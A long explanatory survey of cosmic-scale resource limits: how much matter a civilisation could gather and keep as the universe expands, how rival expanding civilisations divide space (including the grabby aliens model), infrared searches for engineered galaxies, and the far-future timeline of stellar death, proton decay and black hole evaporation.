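The value of moving to a cluster depends on how much of the surrounding matter the cluster will keep. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, derive a simple test. A small body at a distance r from a mass M, moving with the general expansion today, will remain bound if

M > 3 × 10^12 suns × (r/1 megaparsec)³.

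The Virgo cluster is about 16 megaparsecs away, so it would need a mass of about 1.2 × 10^16 suns to hold on to the Milky Way as the universe expands. Busha and colleagues put its mass at no more than 10^14 suns, which is too small by a factor of at least 100. The conclusion that Virgo cannot hold on to the Milky Way agrees with Nagamine and Loeb's simulation.

The test assumes that matter near a cluster still moves with the general expansion. Dünner, Araya and colleagues (2005), in *The Limits of Bound Structures in the Accelerating Universe*, call this incorrect, because the cluster's gravity has been slowing that matter since the Big Bang. When they include the slowing, the 3 in the formula becomes 1.18. Virgo still fails the corrected test. Nagamine and Loeb cite a higher estimate of its pull, equivalent to 7 × 10^14 suns of extra matter in a sphere centred on Virgo and extending to us,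 but this is about a seventh of what the test requires.

Dünner and colleagues then checked both tests in a simulation that ran until distances had grown a hundredfold. They followed 11 large concentrations of matter and recorded which particles stayed:

| | Busha and colleagues' test | Dünner and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the matter inside the boundary that stayed bound | 90% | 72% |
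| Matter outside the boundary that ended up bound, relative to the mass inside | 13% | 0.3% |
| Final bound mass, relative to the mass first inside | 103% | 72% |

The corrected test gives a reliable outer limit, since almost nothing beyond it ever joins the cluster. The older test gives a better estimate of the final mass, because the matter it wrongly includes and the matter it wrongly leaves out nearly cancel. Dünner and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the gravity of neighbouring concentrations, which pulls some matter away. A civilisation collecting matter would presumably start with whatever was about to escape this way, since a small push might keep it.

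Galaxy clusters will keep growing for a while without intervention. The largest in Busha and colleagues' simulation grew from 1.5 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^15 solar masses over the next 40 billion years or so, then stayed nearly constant. In Nagamine and Loeb's model of our own neighbourhood, the Perseus cluster grew from 2.3 × 10^15 to 7.9 × 10^15 solar masses. The heaviest object in Dünner and colleagues' simulation reached only 6.4 × 10^14 solar masses by the end. The simulations covered different regions and defined the edges of clusters differently, which explains at least part of the spread.

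These final masses are about 1,400, 3,200 and 260 times the Local Group's 2.47 × 10^12 suns. By the figures Busha and colleagues use, Virgo is only 20 to 40 times as massive as the Local Group. Loeb's proposal therefore comes close to Hooper's gain of several thousand only if the civilisation travels past Virgo to one of the largest clusters. Reaching Perseus, some 230 million light years away, requires at least 1.4% of light speed.

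### An inventory of matter and energy

Hooper and Loeb both treat starlight as the resource to save, but stars are a small part of the matter in the universe and their light is a tiny part of the energy in stars. Sandberg and colleagues list what a region 100 megaparsecs in radius contains, by mass:

| Form of matter | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Dark matter | 85% |
| Thin gas between galaxies | 14% |
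| Stars, including dead ones | 0.8% |
| Gas within galaxies | 0.3% |
| Black holes | 0.02% |
| Planets, asteroids and other solid bodies | 0.001% |

Dark matter and the gas between galaxies make up 99% of this total, close to the 98% that Ord gives for the affectable universe. Planets and asteroids are the scarcest material, but the only kind that people already know how to build with. Sandberg and colleagues think dark matter might supply energy if its particles can annihilate one another, though it probably could not form machines. They regard dark energy as unusable in principle. Ord points out that if dark energy were usable, it would far exceed every other source, because its total keeps growing as space expands.

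Ord calculates that matter can release 5.7% of its mass as light while falling into a black hole, a figure that applies to black holes that do not rotate. Gas spiralling inwards radiates energy until it reaches the smallest stable orbit, where, according to general relativity, it retains √(8/9), or 94.3%, of its original energy. A typical star radiates about 0.07% of its mass during its life, so a kilogram of stellar material dropped into a black hole can yield about 84 times as much energy as it would have released by shining.

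For a civilisation that could do this, a burnt-out star would be nearly as valuable as a new one, since it would still have almost all its mass. Hooper's upper limit on mass would matter much less, because a heavy star that died on the way could still be worth collecting. His lower limit would also weaken if the civilisation could power the journey with black holes, since it would no longer have to move small stars using only their faint light. But a civilisation that could get so much energy from matter in the Local Group would have less need to bring in more.

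### How much mass survives being moved

Moving matter by rocket uses up some of it. Sandberg and colleagues estimate the loss for the best possible rocket, which turns mass entirely into energy and sends it out at the speed of light. With that exhaust speed, the rocket equation used earlier for the probes gives the fraction of the mass that remains as

m₁/m₀ = exp(−artanh(Δv/c)).

A rocket whose exhaust leaves at the speed of light keeps 90% of its initial mass after changing its speed by 10% of the speed of light, 58% after a change of 50%, and 23% after a change of 90%. Matter at a distance r must at least overcome its recession speed, H₀r, to start moving home. Sandberg and colleagues apply the rocket formula to each shell of space from the edge of a supercluster, at 50 megaparsecs, out to the Hubble sphere, where the required speed reaches that of light. About 35% of the mass within the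 Hubble sphere would get home, some 12,400 times the mass of the supercluster.

This first estimate leaves out the time settlers need to travel out before they can send anything back, during which the galaxies recede faster. To allow for this, Sandberg and colleagues multiply the required speed by e^(H₀r/c) for settlers who travel at the speed of light. Nothing beyond 2.52 billion parsecs, or 8.2 billion light years, can then return, which matches the half-radius limit for a round trip at the speed of light. The collected mass falls to 7.7% of what lies within the Hubble sphere, or about 2,700 times the mass of the supercluster. Most of the reduction comes from the smaller region, which has only 18% of the Hubble sphere's volume. About 42% of the matter inside that region would get home.

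The estimate leaves out the fuel needed to stop, and its first version also leaves out the acceleration of expansion. More importantly, it counts dark matter and thin gas as fuel and cargo. If neither is usable, Sandberg and colleagues expect the yield to fall by a factor of 100, and to fall further because matter must be lifted out of the clusters it comes from. They still think a supercluster could increase its long-term supply by "a few orders of magnitude". That is plausible if one compares the usable matter collected with the usable matter already there. The gain would be only about 27 times if measured against the supercluster's entire mass, including dark matter.

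They also suggest leaving the matter where it is and sending its energy home as a beam of light, perhaps to a black hole that could store it for later use. Conservation of momentum means only half of the radiation can go inwards, and the expansion of the universe weakens the beam as it travels.

Projects of this kind would be visible from far away. In Hooper's scheme, a civilisation that began collecting stars long ago would appear as a region up to tens of megaparsecs in radius with almost no visible stars below two solar masses. Light from the engines of stars in transit might also be visible. Rockets like those in the mass estimate would turn a large part of the mass of whole galaxies into radiation, much of it directed outwards.

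### The largest store in one place

Ord asks how much matter a civilisation could gather in a single bound location, to support one long-lasting project after expansion has isolated it. His lower bound is the largest natural structure within reach, such as Virgo, which has about 1,000 galaxies. His upper bound is around 2 billion galaxies, which includes everything within half the radius of the affectable universe. He notes that subtracting the mass used for transport would lower the upper bound. Multiplying it by the 42% from the rocket calculation gives about 0.8 billion.

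| Strategy | Distance covered, light years | Contents, in galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the Local Group | 5 million | 55 |
| Move to Virgo | 50 million | about 1,000 |
| Collect stars, top speed 1% of c | 65 million | about 1,000 |
| Collect stars, top speed 10% of c | 163 million | about 16,000 |
| Move all matter with ideal rockets | 8.2 billion | about 0.8 billion |
| Ord's ceiling | 8.2 billion | 2 billion |

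The two rows for Hooper's scheme use Ord's average density of galaxies, and the civilisation would get only the suitable stars from each galaxy. At 1% of light speed, collecting stars would yield little more than moving to Virgo, which lies inside the region to be harvested. At 10%, the region holds about 16 times as many galaxies as Virgo. A civilisation could also do both, settling in a large cluster and bringing stars there, so it wouldn't have to pull the cluster's own stars out of its gravity.

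Collecting matter makes sense mainly for a civilisation that needs it all in one place, or that expects to use it much later, when a colder universe might allow more computing for the same energy. A civilisation content with separate settlements could leave the stars where they are, without using any of the stars' energy for transport. It could also use galaxies far beyond the half-radius limit.

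## Sharing space with other expanding civilisations

All the limits so far assume that no other civilisation has claimed the galaxies within range. If others reach some of those galaxies first, a later civilisation could get far fewer than physics alone allows. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates where the border between two expanding civilisations would form.

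Olson assumes that expanding civilisations neither share nor fight, so whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps all of it. Self-copying machines would fill a galaxy much faster than ships could cross to the next one, so the border between two civilisations would be thin. "Civilisation" here can include an artificial agent. Olson adds that even a species with no wish to expand could start an expansion by accident, if it carelessly built a resource-seeking superintelligence like the one Bostrom imagines.

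### Where two expanding spheres meet

Olson assumes that both civilisations spread at the same speed v on the comoving map, because he expects them to run into the same engineering limits. If the older one has already grown to a radius R when the younger one starts, their fronts meet at points that are exactly R farther from the older one's home than from the younger one's. These points form a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the younger civilisation's home. The younger civilisation gets everything on its side of this surface, out to its maximum range.

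Suppose we see a civilisation begin to expand at a distance D, and we launch at once. While its light was travelling to us, its front followed at speed v and covered a distance vD, although we cannot see this yet. Only D(1 − v) is left between us, and each side gets half. If D is three billion light years and v is 80% of the speed of light, the front has already come 2.4 billion light years, and our own expansion in that direction would end after 300 million.

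Dividing Olson's formula for the younger civilisation's final volume by the volume it could have had alone gives its remaining share:

share = ((1 − v)/4) × [2 + 3q(1 + v)/v − q³(1 − v)²(1 + v)/v³],

where v is a fraction of the speed of light, q = D/2X, and X is the radius of the affectable universe, 16.7 billion light years on Olson's figures. The table applies this to a rival three billion light years away and uses Ord's density of galaxies.

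| Speed of both civilisations | Galaxies in range without a rival | Share left | Galaxies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of c | 0.47 billion | 55% | 0.26 billion |
| 50% of c | 2.2 billion | 35% | 0.77 billion |
| 75% of c | 7.4 billion | 16% | 1.2 billion |
| 90% of c | 12.8 billion | 6% | 0.82 billion |
| 99% of c | 17.0 billion | 0.6% | 0.11 billion |

Faster spacecraft help the younger civilisation only up to about 75% of the speed of light. Above that, it loses more to the rival's head start than it gains from the extra range. Below about 8%, the two never meet, so the younger one loses nothing. Olson concludes that almost any plausible sighting of a rival would mean some loss.

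The distance to the rival matters surprisingly little. With expansion at 75% of light speed, a rival just beyond our supercluster would leave us 13% of our range, and one eight billion light years away would leave us 23%. Olson doubts that we would see a rival much farther away than that, because the light now reaching us from there left before the universe was ready for advanced life.

Two visible rivals could enclose us completely. If both were three billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, and they expanded at the same speed as us, we would meet a border in every direction as long as that speed was above 76% of the speed of light. If they were on opposite sides of the sky, the speed would only need to be above 29% of the speed of light.

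### Why a fast rival gives little warning

If we ignore changes in the expansion rate, a civilisation's front arrives D(1/v − 1) years after the first light from it, where D is the distance it travels in light years and v is its speed as a fraction of the speed of light. A front that starts a billion light years away gives a billion years' warning at half the speed of light, 110 million years at 90% and ten million at 99%.

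Fast rivals are unlikely to be visible at any particular time. Light that set out at a given past moment could have reached us by now from anywhere within a sphere around us, and an expansion front that set out at the same moment could have reached us from anywhere within a smaller sphere. The smaller sphere has v³ times the volume of the larger, where v is the front's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. A civilisation that began inside the smaller sphere would already be here, so we can see only those that began in the shell between the two. The shell makes up 88% of the larger sphere's volume if the front moves at half the speed of light, 27% at 90% and 3% at 99%.

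As far as anyone knows, no other civilisation has reached us. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why not, usually concerns the stars of our own Galaxy, but Armstrong and Sandberg point out that probes could also have come from other galaxies. Light that left its source 5.2 billion years ago has covered 6.3 billion light years of comoving distance. Using Ord's figure for the density of galaxies, ships that left at that time and kept up half the speed of light could have reached us from about 120 million galaxies, or from 930 million at 99% of the speed of light. If one galaxy in 40 million had launched such an expansion by then, at half the speed of light, the chance that none would have reached us is 5%.

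If expanding civilisations prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy, the absence of visitors does not show that expanding civilisations are extremely rare. New civilisations would arise only in unoccupied space, so they would find no visitors however common expansion is elsewhere.

### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) builds a model around this selection effect. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. No other grabby civilisation can start inside its territory. The model has three parameters: a power n that describes how the chance of a grabby civilisation starting rises with time, a timescale that sets how common such starts are overall, and the speed of expansion.

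The power comes from the idea that evolution must pass through several "hard steps" in order, each of which normally takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. On planets where evolution completes every step, the hard steps and the time left at the end are all equally long on average.

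Earth's history gives a rough value for n. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which 1.1 billion remain. If each interval should last 5.4/(n + 1) billion years, the remaining time implies 3.9 steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies 12.5 steps. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

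They use today's date to set the timescale. If humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and our place and time are not unusual, then today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is a sample from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. They treat us as equally likely to be the first, the last or anywhere in between. The date is evidence even if our descendants never expand, because the argument requires only some chance that they will.

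Hanson and colleagues infer how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that we see none in the sky. A grabby civilisation's territory would usually look much larger than the full Moon, so astronomers should have noticed it. If these civilisations expanded at half the speed of light, with n = 6, more than three quarters of new civilisations would already see such a territory when they began. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit our seeing none very badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

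The model places possible births of civilisations at random in space, with dates that follow the power law, and deletes any birth in territory that an earlier one has already reached. The table shows the middle half of the results for two combinations of parameters.

| | 50% of c, n = 6 | 75% of c, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a civilisation's start until it meets another | 0.49 to 2.2 billion years | 0.19 to 0.88 billion years |
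| Share of space still empty when it starts | 32% to 83% | 29% to 81% |

Overall, they estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. If borders stayed where the civilisations first met, each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

Even 30 million galaxies is only 0.15% of the 20 billion in the affectable universe. Hanson and colleagues include more small galaxies than Ord does, which raises the total in the same volume to about 38 billion and lowers the proportion to 0.08%. Their range corresponds to spheres with radii between 230 million and 1.5 billion light years, whereas light could reach 16.5 billion light years. If they are right, rivals limit a civilisation's reach far more than dark energy does.

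Delay also loses a civilisation more territory when it has neighbours. If it starts T years late, neighbours expanding at speed v gain a distance vT, and each border ends up vT/2 closer to its home. At half the speed of light, a year's delay loses between one part in two billion and one part in 300 million of the final territory, compared with Ord's figure of one part in five billion for an empty universe. Even so, a gain of one percentage point in the chance of survival would justify a delay of at least three million years. The lost galaxies also go to the neighbours instead of staying empty, so how bad the loss is depends on what the neighbours do with them.

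### Is humanity early?

The main argument for the model is that it explains why we exist so early. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable a thousand times as long as another is up to 10^18 times as likely to produce advanced life. Almost all civilisations should then arise in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, Hanson and colleagues find that today's date falls within the first 1% of arrivals in nearly all the cases they try. Even if no planet stays habitable beyond ten billion years, with six hard steps we would still be in roughly the first tenth.

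Grabby aliens would explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. Once they have filled space, no later civilisation can find itself in an empty universe as we do, so any civilisation that does must have arisen early.

A rival explanation is that small, long-lived stars have no habitable planets, perhaps because their flares strip away atmospheres or because one side of the planet always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this works only if smaller stars are almost completely lifeless, not just less likely to host life, and many of their planets may be ocean worlds that escape most of these problems. The puzzle is smaller, however, if there were only one or two hard steps and planets rarely last much longer than Earth. The evidence about the number of steps is weak because it consists of a few dates from a single planet.

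*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds the model in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. The model implies occupied and empty patches up to billions of light years across, whereas matter evens out over about 250 million light years. The model still treats no place as special, because it gives every region the same chance of producing a civilisation. The paper accepts that astronomers could test the model by searching far from our neighbourhood.

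Some simplifications also affect the numbers. The power law fits worst if humanity is among the first grabby civilisations, the case in which we would have the most room and the longest wait before meeting another. For most of their results, Hanson and colleagues assume the universe expands as if it contained only matter, so the civilisations' fronts eventually fill all of space. The accelerating expansion of the real universe could prevent widely separated civilisations from ever meeting, but it would make little difference to neighbours who meet within two billion years.

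The model also implies that, with n = 6, our galaxy has probably never had another civilisation unless more than 10,000 quiet ones arise for each one that turns grabby. For another to be active in our galaxy now, the ratio must exceed ten million, even if each quiet civilisation lasts a million years. Ratios that high would mean that our own chances of expanding are probably very poor.

### Reasoning from our own existence

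Treating our date as a random draw from the dates of similar civilisations uses the self-sampling assumption. The self-indication assumption instead favours a theory in proportion to how many observers in exactly our situation it leads us to expect. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) applies the self-indication assumption to the unknown rate α at which expanding civilisations appear.

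He starts by giving every order of magnitude of α equal weight, which makes the prior probability proportional to 1/α. More expanding civilisations imply more civilisations at our own stage, so the rule multiplies the prior by α, which cancels the 1/α. We must also have arisen in unoccupied space, and the share of space still unoccupied today is exp(−αv³s), where s combines the volumes that fronts could have crossed with the history of planet formation. Only this exponential remains, and it confines α to about three orders of magnitude, however vague the starting assumptions were.

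The chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible from here is then 1 − v³, and the expected number visible is 1/v³ − 1. It also follows that the share of space already taken is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100%. Its average, 50%, is close to the estimate by Hanson and colleagues, who use different assumptions.

The last two columns of the table show how the averages change if a complete survey of the sky finds nobody.

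| Speed | Chance that one is visible | Expected number visible | Taken today, if a survey finds none | Taken eventually, if a survey finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of c | 97% | 36 | 3% | 82% |
| 50% of c | 88% | 7 | 11% | 95% |
| 80% of c | 49% | 0.95 | 34% | 99% |
| 99% of c | 3% | 0.03 | 49% | 99% |

Even if a survey of the sky finds no other expanding civilisations, others would therefore end up with most of the universe, unless expansion is slow. The two approaches differ much more in how many others they predict. After such a survey, Olson's average rate implies at most about 15 new expanding civilisations per billion years in a volume the size of the affectable universe. Hanson and colleagues estimate territory sizes that would divide the same volume among 1,300 to 380,000 civilisations. The estimates differ mainly because Olson's model spreads the births of civilisations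 over many billions of years, following planet formation, while the steep power law used by Hanson and colleagues bunches them together, so that many start before any has expanded far.

Olson considers the self-indication assumption the weakest part of his argument. Critics illustrate the problem with a "presumptuous philosopher" who is so sure the universe must contain many observers that he keeps betting on it despite growing evidence against it. A philosopher who followed Olson's argument would be less extreme, because too many expanding civilisations would leave no room for people like us, but he would still claim to know α quite precisely without making any astronomical observations.

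Whom we compare ourselves with can even reverse the conclusion. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues that we should expect our civilisation to span the galaxy, since a random observer would most likely live in a large one. Ours does not, so either almost no civilisations grow large, for reasons nobody has identified, or the reasoning is mistaken. Olson, and Hanson and colleagues, avoid this result by comparing us only with civilisations that arise in unoccupied space. Someone who compares us with all observers would take our small numbers as evidence that we have few or no expanding rivals.

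### Looking for engineered galaxies

Telescopes offer evidence that depends less on such choices. A civilisation that collected most of its galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as waste heat, so the galaxy would look dim in visible light and bright in the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search* used data from the WISE infrared satellite to check about 100,000 galaxies for this pattern. None appeared to be turning more than 85% of its starlight into heat. About 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning over half of their starlight into heat, but dust around newborn stars can produce the same glow. The search would have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light.

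*The Search for Technosignatures* describes several other methods. Astronomers can predict a spiral galaxy's brightness from its rotation speed, so they have looked for galaxies that are dimmer than predicted and then checked them in the infrared. Collectors around giant black holes would also give off detectable heat. According to one calculation, a galaxy enclosed entirely in a black box would still appear in the Planck satellite's catalogue. As of 2026, none of these methods has produced a promising candidate. The review suggests that very advanced civilisations may concentrate in small areas instead of spreading out, though the results fit equally well with there being none within view.

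The results do little to test the grabby model, which would place the nearest occupied space hundreds of millions of light years away or more. A better test would look for large groups of altered galaxies at much greater distances. The review cites earlier estimates by Olson that such a group might lie about a billion light years away and cover 0.1% to 1% of the sky, at least ten times the Moon's apparent width.

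### Expansion that nobody can see

All of these models' inferences from the empty sky assume that occupied galaxies look different. If the differences are too subtle for anyone to have noticed, the empty sky can't be used to set a lower limit on the speed of expansion. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could then search for faint circular borders, which would be more common if expansion is slow.

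In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a conceptual paper mainly about our own Galaxy, Ivliev (2026) argues that we should expect expansion to be invisible. Once AI systems can run and extend industry away from their home planet, sending machines to other stars becomes a form of insurance that requires few resources. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has only 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy and could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years. Cautious planners would keep such probes few, small and mostly dormant, and would strictly limit copying. The probes would carry archives, instruments and perhaps genomes, and would not need to enclose stars.

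Ivliev argues that sending probes is worthwhile as insurance when pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster at home, V is the value of what would survive elsewhere and c is the cost of the probes. This assumes that the backups would work, and making them work is the hardest part. His stronger point, which Armstrong and Sandberg also make about self-copying probes, is that complete silence would require every civilisation to hold back.

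Olson gives two reasons to doubt that expansion would stay invisible. The technology for collecting starlight is not especially difficult, and a civilisation that travels between galaxies for resources would presumably use them. He allows that some civilisations might hide until late in cosmic history to avoid influencing potential competitors. A civilisation might also put off its large projects until the universe is colder.

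Civilisations we cannot see would not necessarily limit our reach. A network that used a tiny part of each system's material would leave nearly all of it for later arrivals, unless its purpose was to keep them out. Hidden civilisations that intended to use or defend whole galaxies would restrict us as much as visible ones, but we would learn of them only on arrival.

Ivliev's version is easier to test than the idea that distant galaxies have hidden owners, because quiet probes should have reached our neighbourhood if old civilisations ever launched them nearby. He proposes searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive machines, and nearby planets for unexplained lights or traces of industry. He interprets the silence so far as a sign that no such civilisation ever arose close enough to reach us. Finding nothing in careful searches of these places would strengthen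 that view, but would be little evidence about galaxies billions of light years away.

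## The far-future timetable: from the last stars to an empty universe

Even if a civilisation had no rivals, its resources would run down. Stars burn out, galaxies lose their stars, and matter may be unstable. Adams and Laughlin (1996), in *A Dying Universe*, worked out the order in which this should happen. They wrote shortly before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and they left open whether it would expand for ever or collapse. Most of their dates still hold, because the processes take place inside stars and galaxies. But acceleration means that superclusters never finish assembling, and that anything that escapes from the Local Group is lost for good.

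The table gives the sequence with that correction and newer figures for proton decay and black holes. The last column is the power an agent could collect if it let each process run its natural course.

| Years from now | Process | Power available |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 to 10^14 | Galaxies run out of gas and the last ordinary stars die | about 10^10 Suns per large galaxy until late in the period |
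| 10^14 to 10^19 | Colliding brown dwarfs form an occasional new star | a few per cent of one Sun per galaxy |
| 10^19 to 10^20 | Galaxies eject most of their dead stars | little, and widely scattered |
| more than 10^34, perhaps 10^37 | Protons decay, if they are unstable | 400 watts per white dwarf, for a lifetime of 10^37 years |
| 2 × 10^67 | A black hole of one solar mass evaporates | 9 × 10^-29 watts at the start |
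| 5 × 10^96 | A black hole of six billion solar masses evaporates | 2.5 × 10^-48 watts at the start |

### The end of starlight

At their present rate, spiral galaxies would turn all their gas into stars in 5 to 15 billion years, but the rate should fall as the gas runs down. If the rate stays proportional to the remaining gas, a galaxy with ten billion solar masses of gas would take about 23 (ln 10^10) times as long, or 120 to 350 billion years, to get down to one solar mass. Dying stars also return gas to space, which lengthens this by a factor of three or four. Allowing for this and other uncertainties, Adams and Laughlin expect ordinary star formation to end between 10^12 and 10^14 years from now.

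The smallest stars, with about 0.08 solar masses, last more than 10^13 years, so they die at around the same time. They live so long because they are faint and because they keep mixing their contents, which lets them burn nearly all their hydrogen. They also brighten with age. A star of 0.2 solar masses will shine for a while about as brightly as the Sun does now, so a galaxy could still give off the light of ten billion Suns a trillion years from now.

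After the last ordinary stars burn out, about 55% of the remaining objects are white dwarfs, the dense cores of dead stars. The other 45% are brown dwarfs, which were always too light to burn hydrogen and so still have their fuel. Two brown dwarfs should collide somewhere in the galaxy about once every 10^11 years, often forming a small star. Each star would last about 2.5 × 10^13 years, so about a hundred would be shining at any time.

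An agent would still have large sources of energy after the stars stop shining. Even the smallest stars radiate less than 1% of their mass, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A white dwarf of half a solar mass, fed slowly into a black hole, could supply humanity's present power use for about 10^25 years.

### Galaxies come apart

Stars in a galaxy tug on each other as they pass. Over many encounters some gain enough speed to escape, and those left behind sink closer together. Adams and Laughlin estimate the time for these encounters to reshuffle a galaxy's orbits as

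τ = (R/v) × N/(12 ln(N/2)),

where R is the galaxy's size, v is the typical random speed of its stars and N is their number. For R = 33,000 light years, v = 40 kilometres per second and N = 10^11, this gives about 8 × 10^16 years. Escape takes roughly a hundred times as long, or 10^19 years. Planets go sooner. A passing star should detach a planet at Earth's distance from its star after about 10^15 years.

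Orbiting stars also drift inwards as they lose energy to gravitational waves, which takes about 10^24 years, and the central black hole captures stars that come too close, which takes about 10^30 years. Ejection is faster than both, so Adams and Laughlin expect only 1% to 10% of the stars to end up in the central black hole, which would grow to between 10^9 and 10^10 solar masses.

In their account, ejected stars could still belong to a supercluster, where roaming black holes might pick them up. Accelerating expansion rules this out. Once a dead star drifts more than about five million light years from the Local Group, dark energy carries it away. Its distance then doubles every 12 billion years, and it crosses the event horizon after 12 doublings, or some 140 billion years. For an agent, this dispersal is a much larger loss than the burning of the stars. To prevent it, the agent would have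 to correct orbits or gather the dead stars, and would have 10^19 years to do so.

White dwarfs that stay in their galaxy might have another source of heat. If dark matter consists of hypothetical particles called WIMPs, which can annihilate each other, a white dwarf would capture them as it moved through the galaxy. Adams and Laughlin calculate that their annihilation would yield about 10^15 watts per star and keep the star's surface at 63 kelvin until the supply ran out, around 10^25 years from now. A star ejected from its galaxy would leave most of these particles behind.

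### Whether protons decay

Every atomic nucleus contains protons. Many theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons eventually decay, for example into a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and a particle called a neutral pion, which at once becomes light. In the simplest theories the lifetime is about

10^37 years × (M/10^16 GeV)^4,

where M is the mass of an undiscovered particle that causes the decay, in the energy units that particle physicists use. A tenfold change in M changes the lifetime ten-thousandfold, so theory alone cannot supply a date.

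Experiments set a lower limit on the proton's lifetime by watching many protons at once. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors tens of thousands of tons of water for flashes of light from decaying protons. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) used data equivalent to watching 450,000 tons of water, which contain about 1.5 × 10^35 protons, for a year. If the lifetime were 10^34 years, about 15 of those protons should have decayed. The paper sets a lower limit of 2.4 × 10^34 years, at 90% confidence, for decay into a positron and a neutral pion.

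Each limit applies to one kind of decay. *Search for proton decay into three charged leptons* (2020) reports a limit of 3.4 × 10^34 years for the best-constrained decay it covers. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) reports limits of 7.2 × 10^33 and 4.5 × 10^33 years for two decays that had been tested less well. Each of those two searches found one candidate event, about what particles from the atmosphere would produce without any proton decay.

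Adams and Laughlin take 10^37 years as a representative proton lifetime. Proton decay would then give a white dwarf of one solar mass a power output of 400 watts and keep its surface at 0.06 kelvin. A hundred billion such stars would produce 4 × 10^13 watts, the same order of magnitude as humanity's present power use. Power is inversely proportional to the proton lifetime, so if the lifetime were at the experimental lower limit, each star would produce about 160 kilowatts. Decay converts the whole mass into energy. About a third leaves as neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, but the rest is still far more than stars or infalling matter can release.

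Proton decay would also destroy the agent's machines, which contain protons too. After one proton lifetime, 63% of any object would be gone. A white dwarf would turn into a ball of hydrogen, shrink to the mass of Jupiter and then cease to be a star after about 21 proton lifetimes.

Protons may also be stable against all the simplest decays. Adams and Laughlin list slower ways they could decay, including one through microscopic black holes that could take anywhere from 10^46 to 10^169 years. They think protons will probably decay in some way within 10^200 years. If they don't, cold matter could outlast every ordinary black hole.

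### Why large black holes last so long

Black holes are the longest-lasting store of energy that anyone knows how to describe. Proton decay hardly affects them, but Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that they radiate as if they had a temperature

T = ħc³/(8πGMk),

where M is the mass and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Heavier holes are colder. A hot surface radiates power in proportion to its area times T⁴. The hole's radius is proportional to M, so its area grows as M², while T⁴ falls as 1/M⁴. The power is therefore proportional to 1/M². Because the hole pays for this radiation with its mass,

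dM/dt = −K/M²,

where K is a constant. Multiplying by M² and adding up the loss until nothing remains gives a lifetime of M³/3K. Twice the mass lasts eight times as long.

| | One solar mass | M87*, about six billion solar masses |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 6 × 10^-8 kelvin | 1 × 10^-17 kelvin |
| Power at the start | 9 × 10^-29 watts | 2.5 × 10^-48 watts |
| Lifetime | 2 × 10^67 years | 5 × 10^96 years |

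These figures assume the black hole is a perfect radiator of light, and a full calculation changes them by modest factors. Adams and Laughlin's coefficient gives only 10^65 years for one solar mass. Their formula produces that figure if the hole emits about a hundred kinds of particle, but a hole of this mass is too cold to emit any except massless ones.

These black holes can't begin to evaporate yet because they are colder than the microwave background and absorb more than they emit. Expansion should cool the background below the temperature of a solar-mass black hole in about 300 billion years, and below that of M87*, the giant black hole in the galaxy M87, in about 700 billion years.

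An evaporating black hole eventually releases all its mass as radiation, but M87* would at first need some 5 × 10^21 years to emit the energy of one photon of green light. Half of its mass comes out in the last eighth of its life. An agent could get more power by dividing its matter among several smaller holes. Ten equal holes emit a thousand times the power of a single hole with the same total mass, but last only a thousandth as long.

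### A claim that dead stars evaporate too

Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024), in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, argue that objects can evaporate without an event horizon. Quantum theory describes empty space as full of pairs of particles that appear briefly and annihilate each other. A strong enough electric field can pull such a pair apart and make both particles real, which physicists call the Schwinger effect. Falcke and colleagues propose that the curvature of space around any massive object has a similar effect. They find that an object's lifetime scales with its density, ρ, as ρ^(-3/2), and calculate lifetimes of about 10^68 years for a neutron star, 3 × 10^78 years for a heavy white dwarf and 3 × 10^89 years for the Moon.

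This would matter only if protons were otherwise stable, since the proton decay predicted by the simplest theories would destroy these objects much sooner. For stable protons, Falcke and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Caplan that white dwarfs could last up to 10^1100 years. They concede that their model uses an approximate formula and idealised stars of constant density, and that there is little hope of ever testing the effect on a large object.

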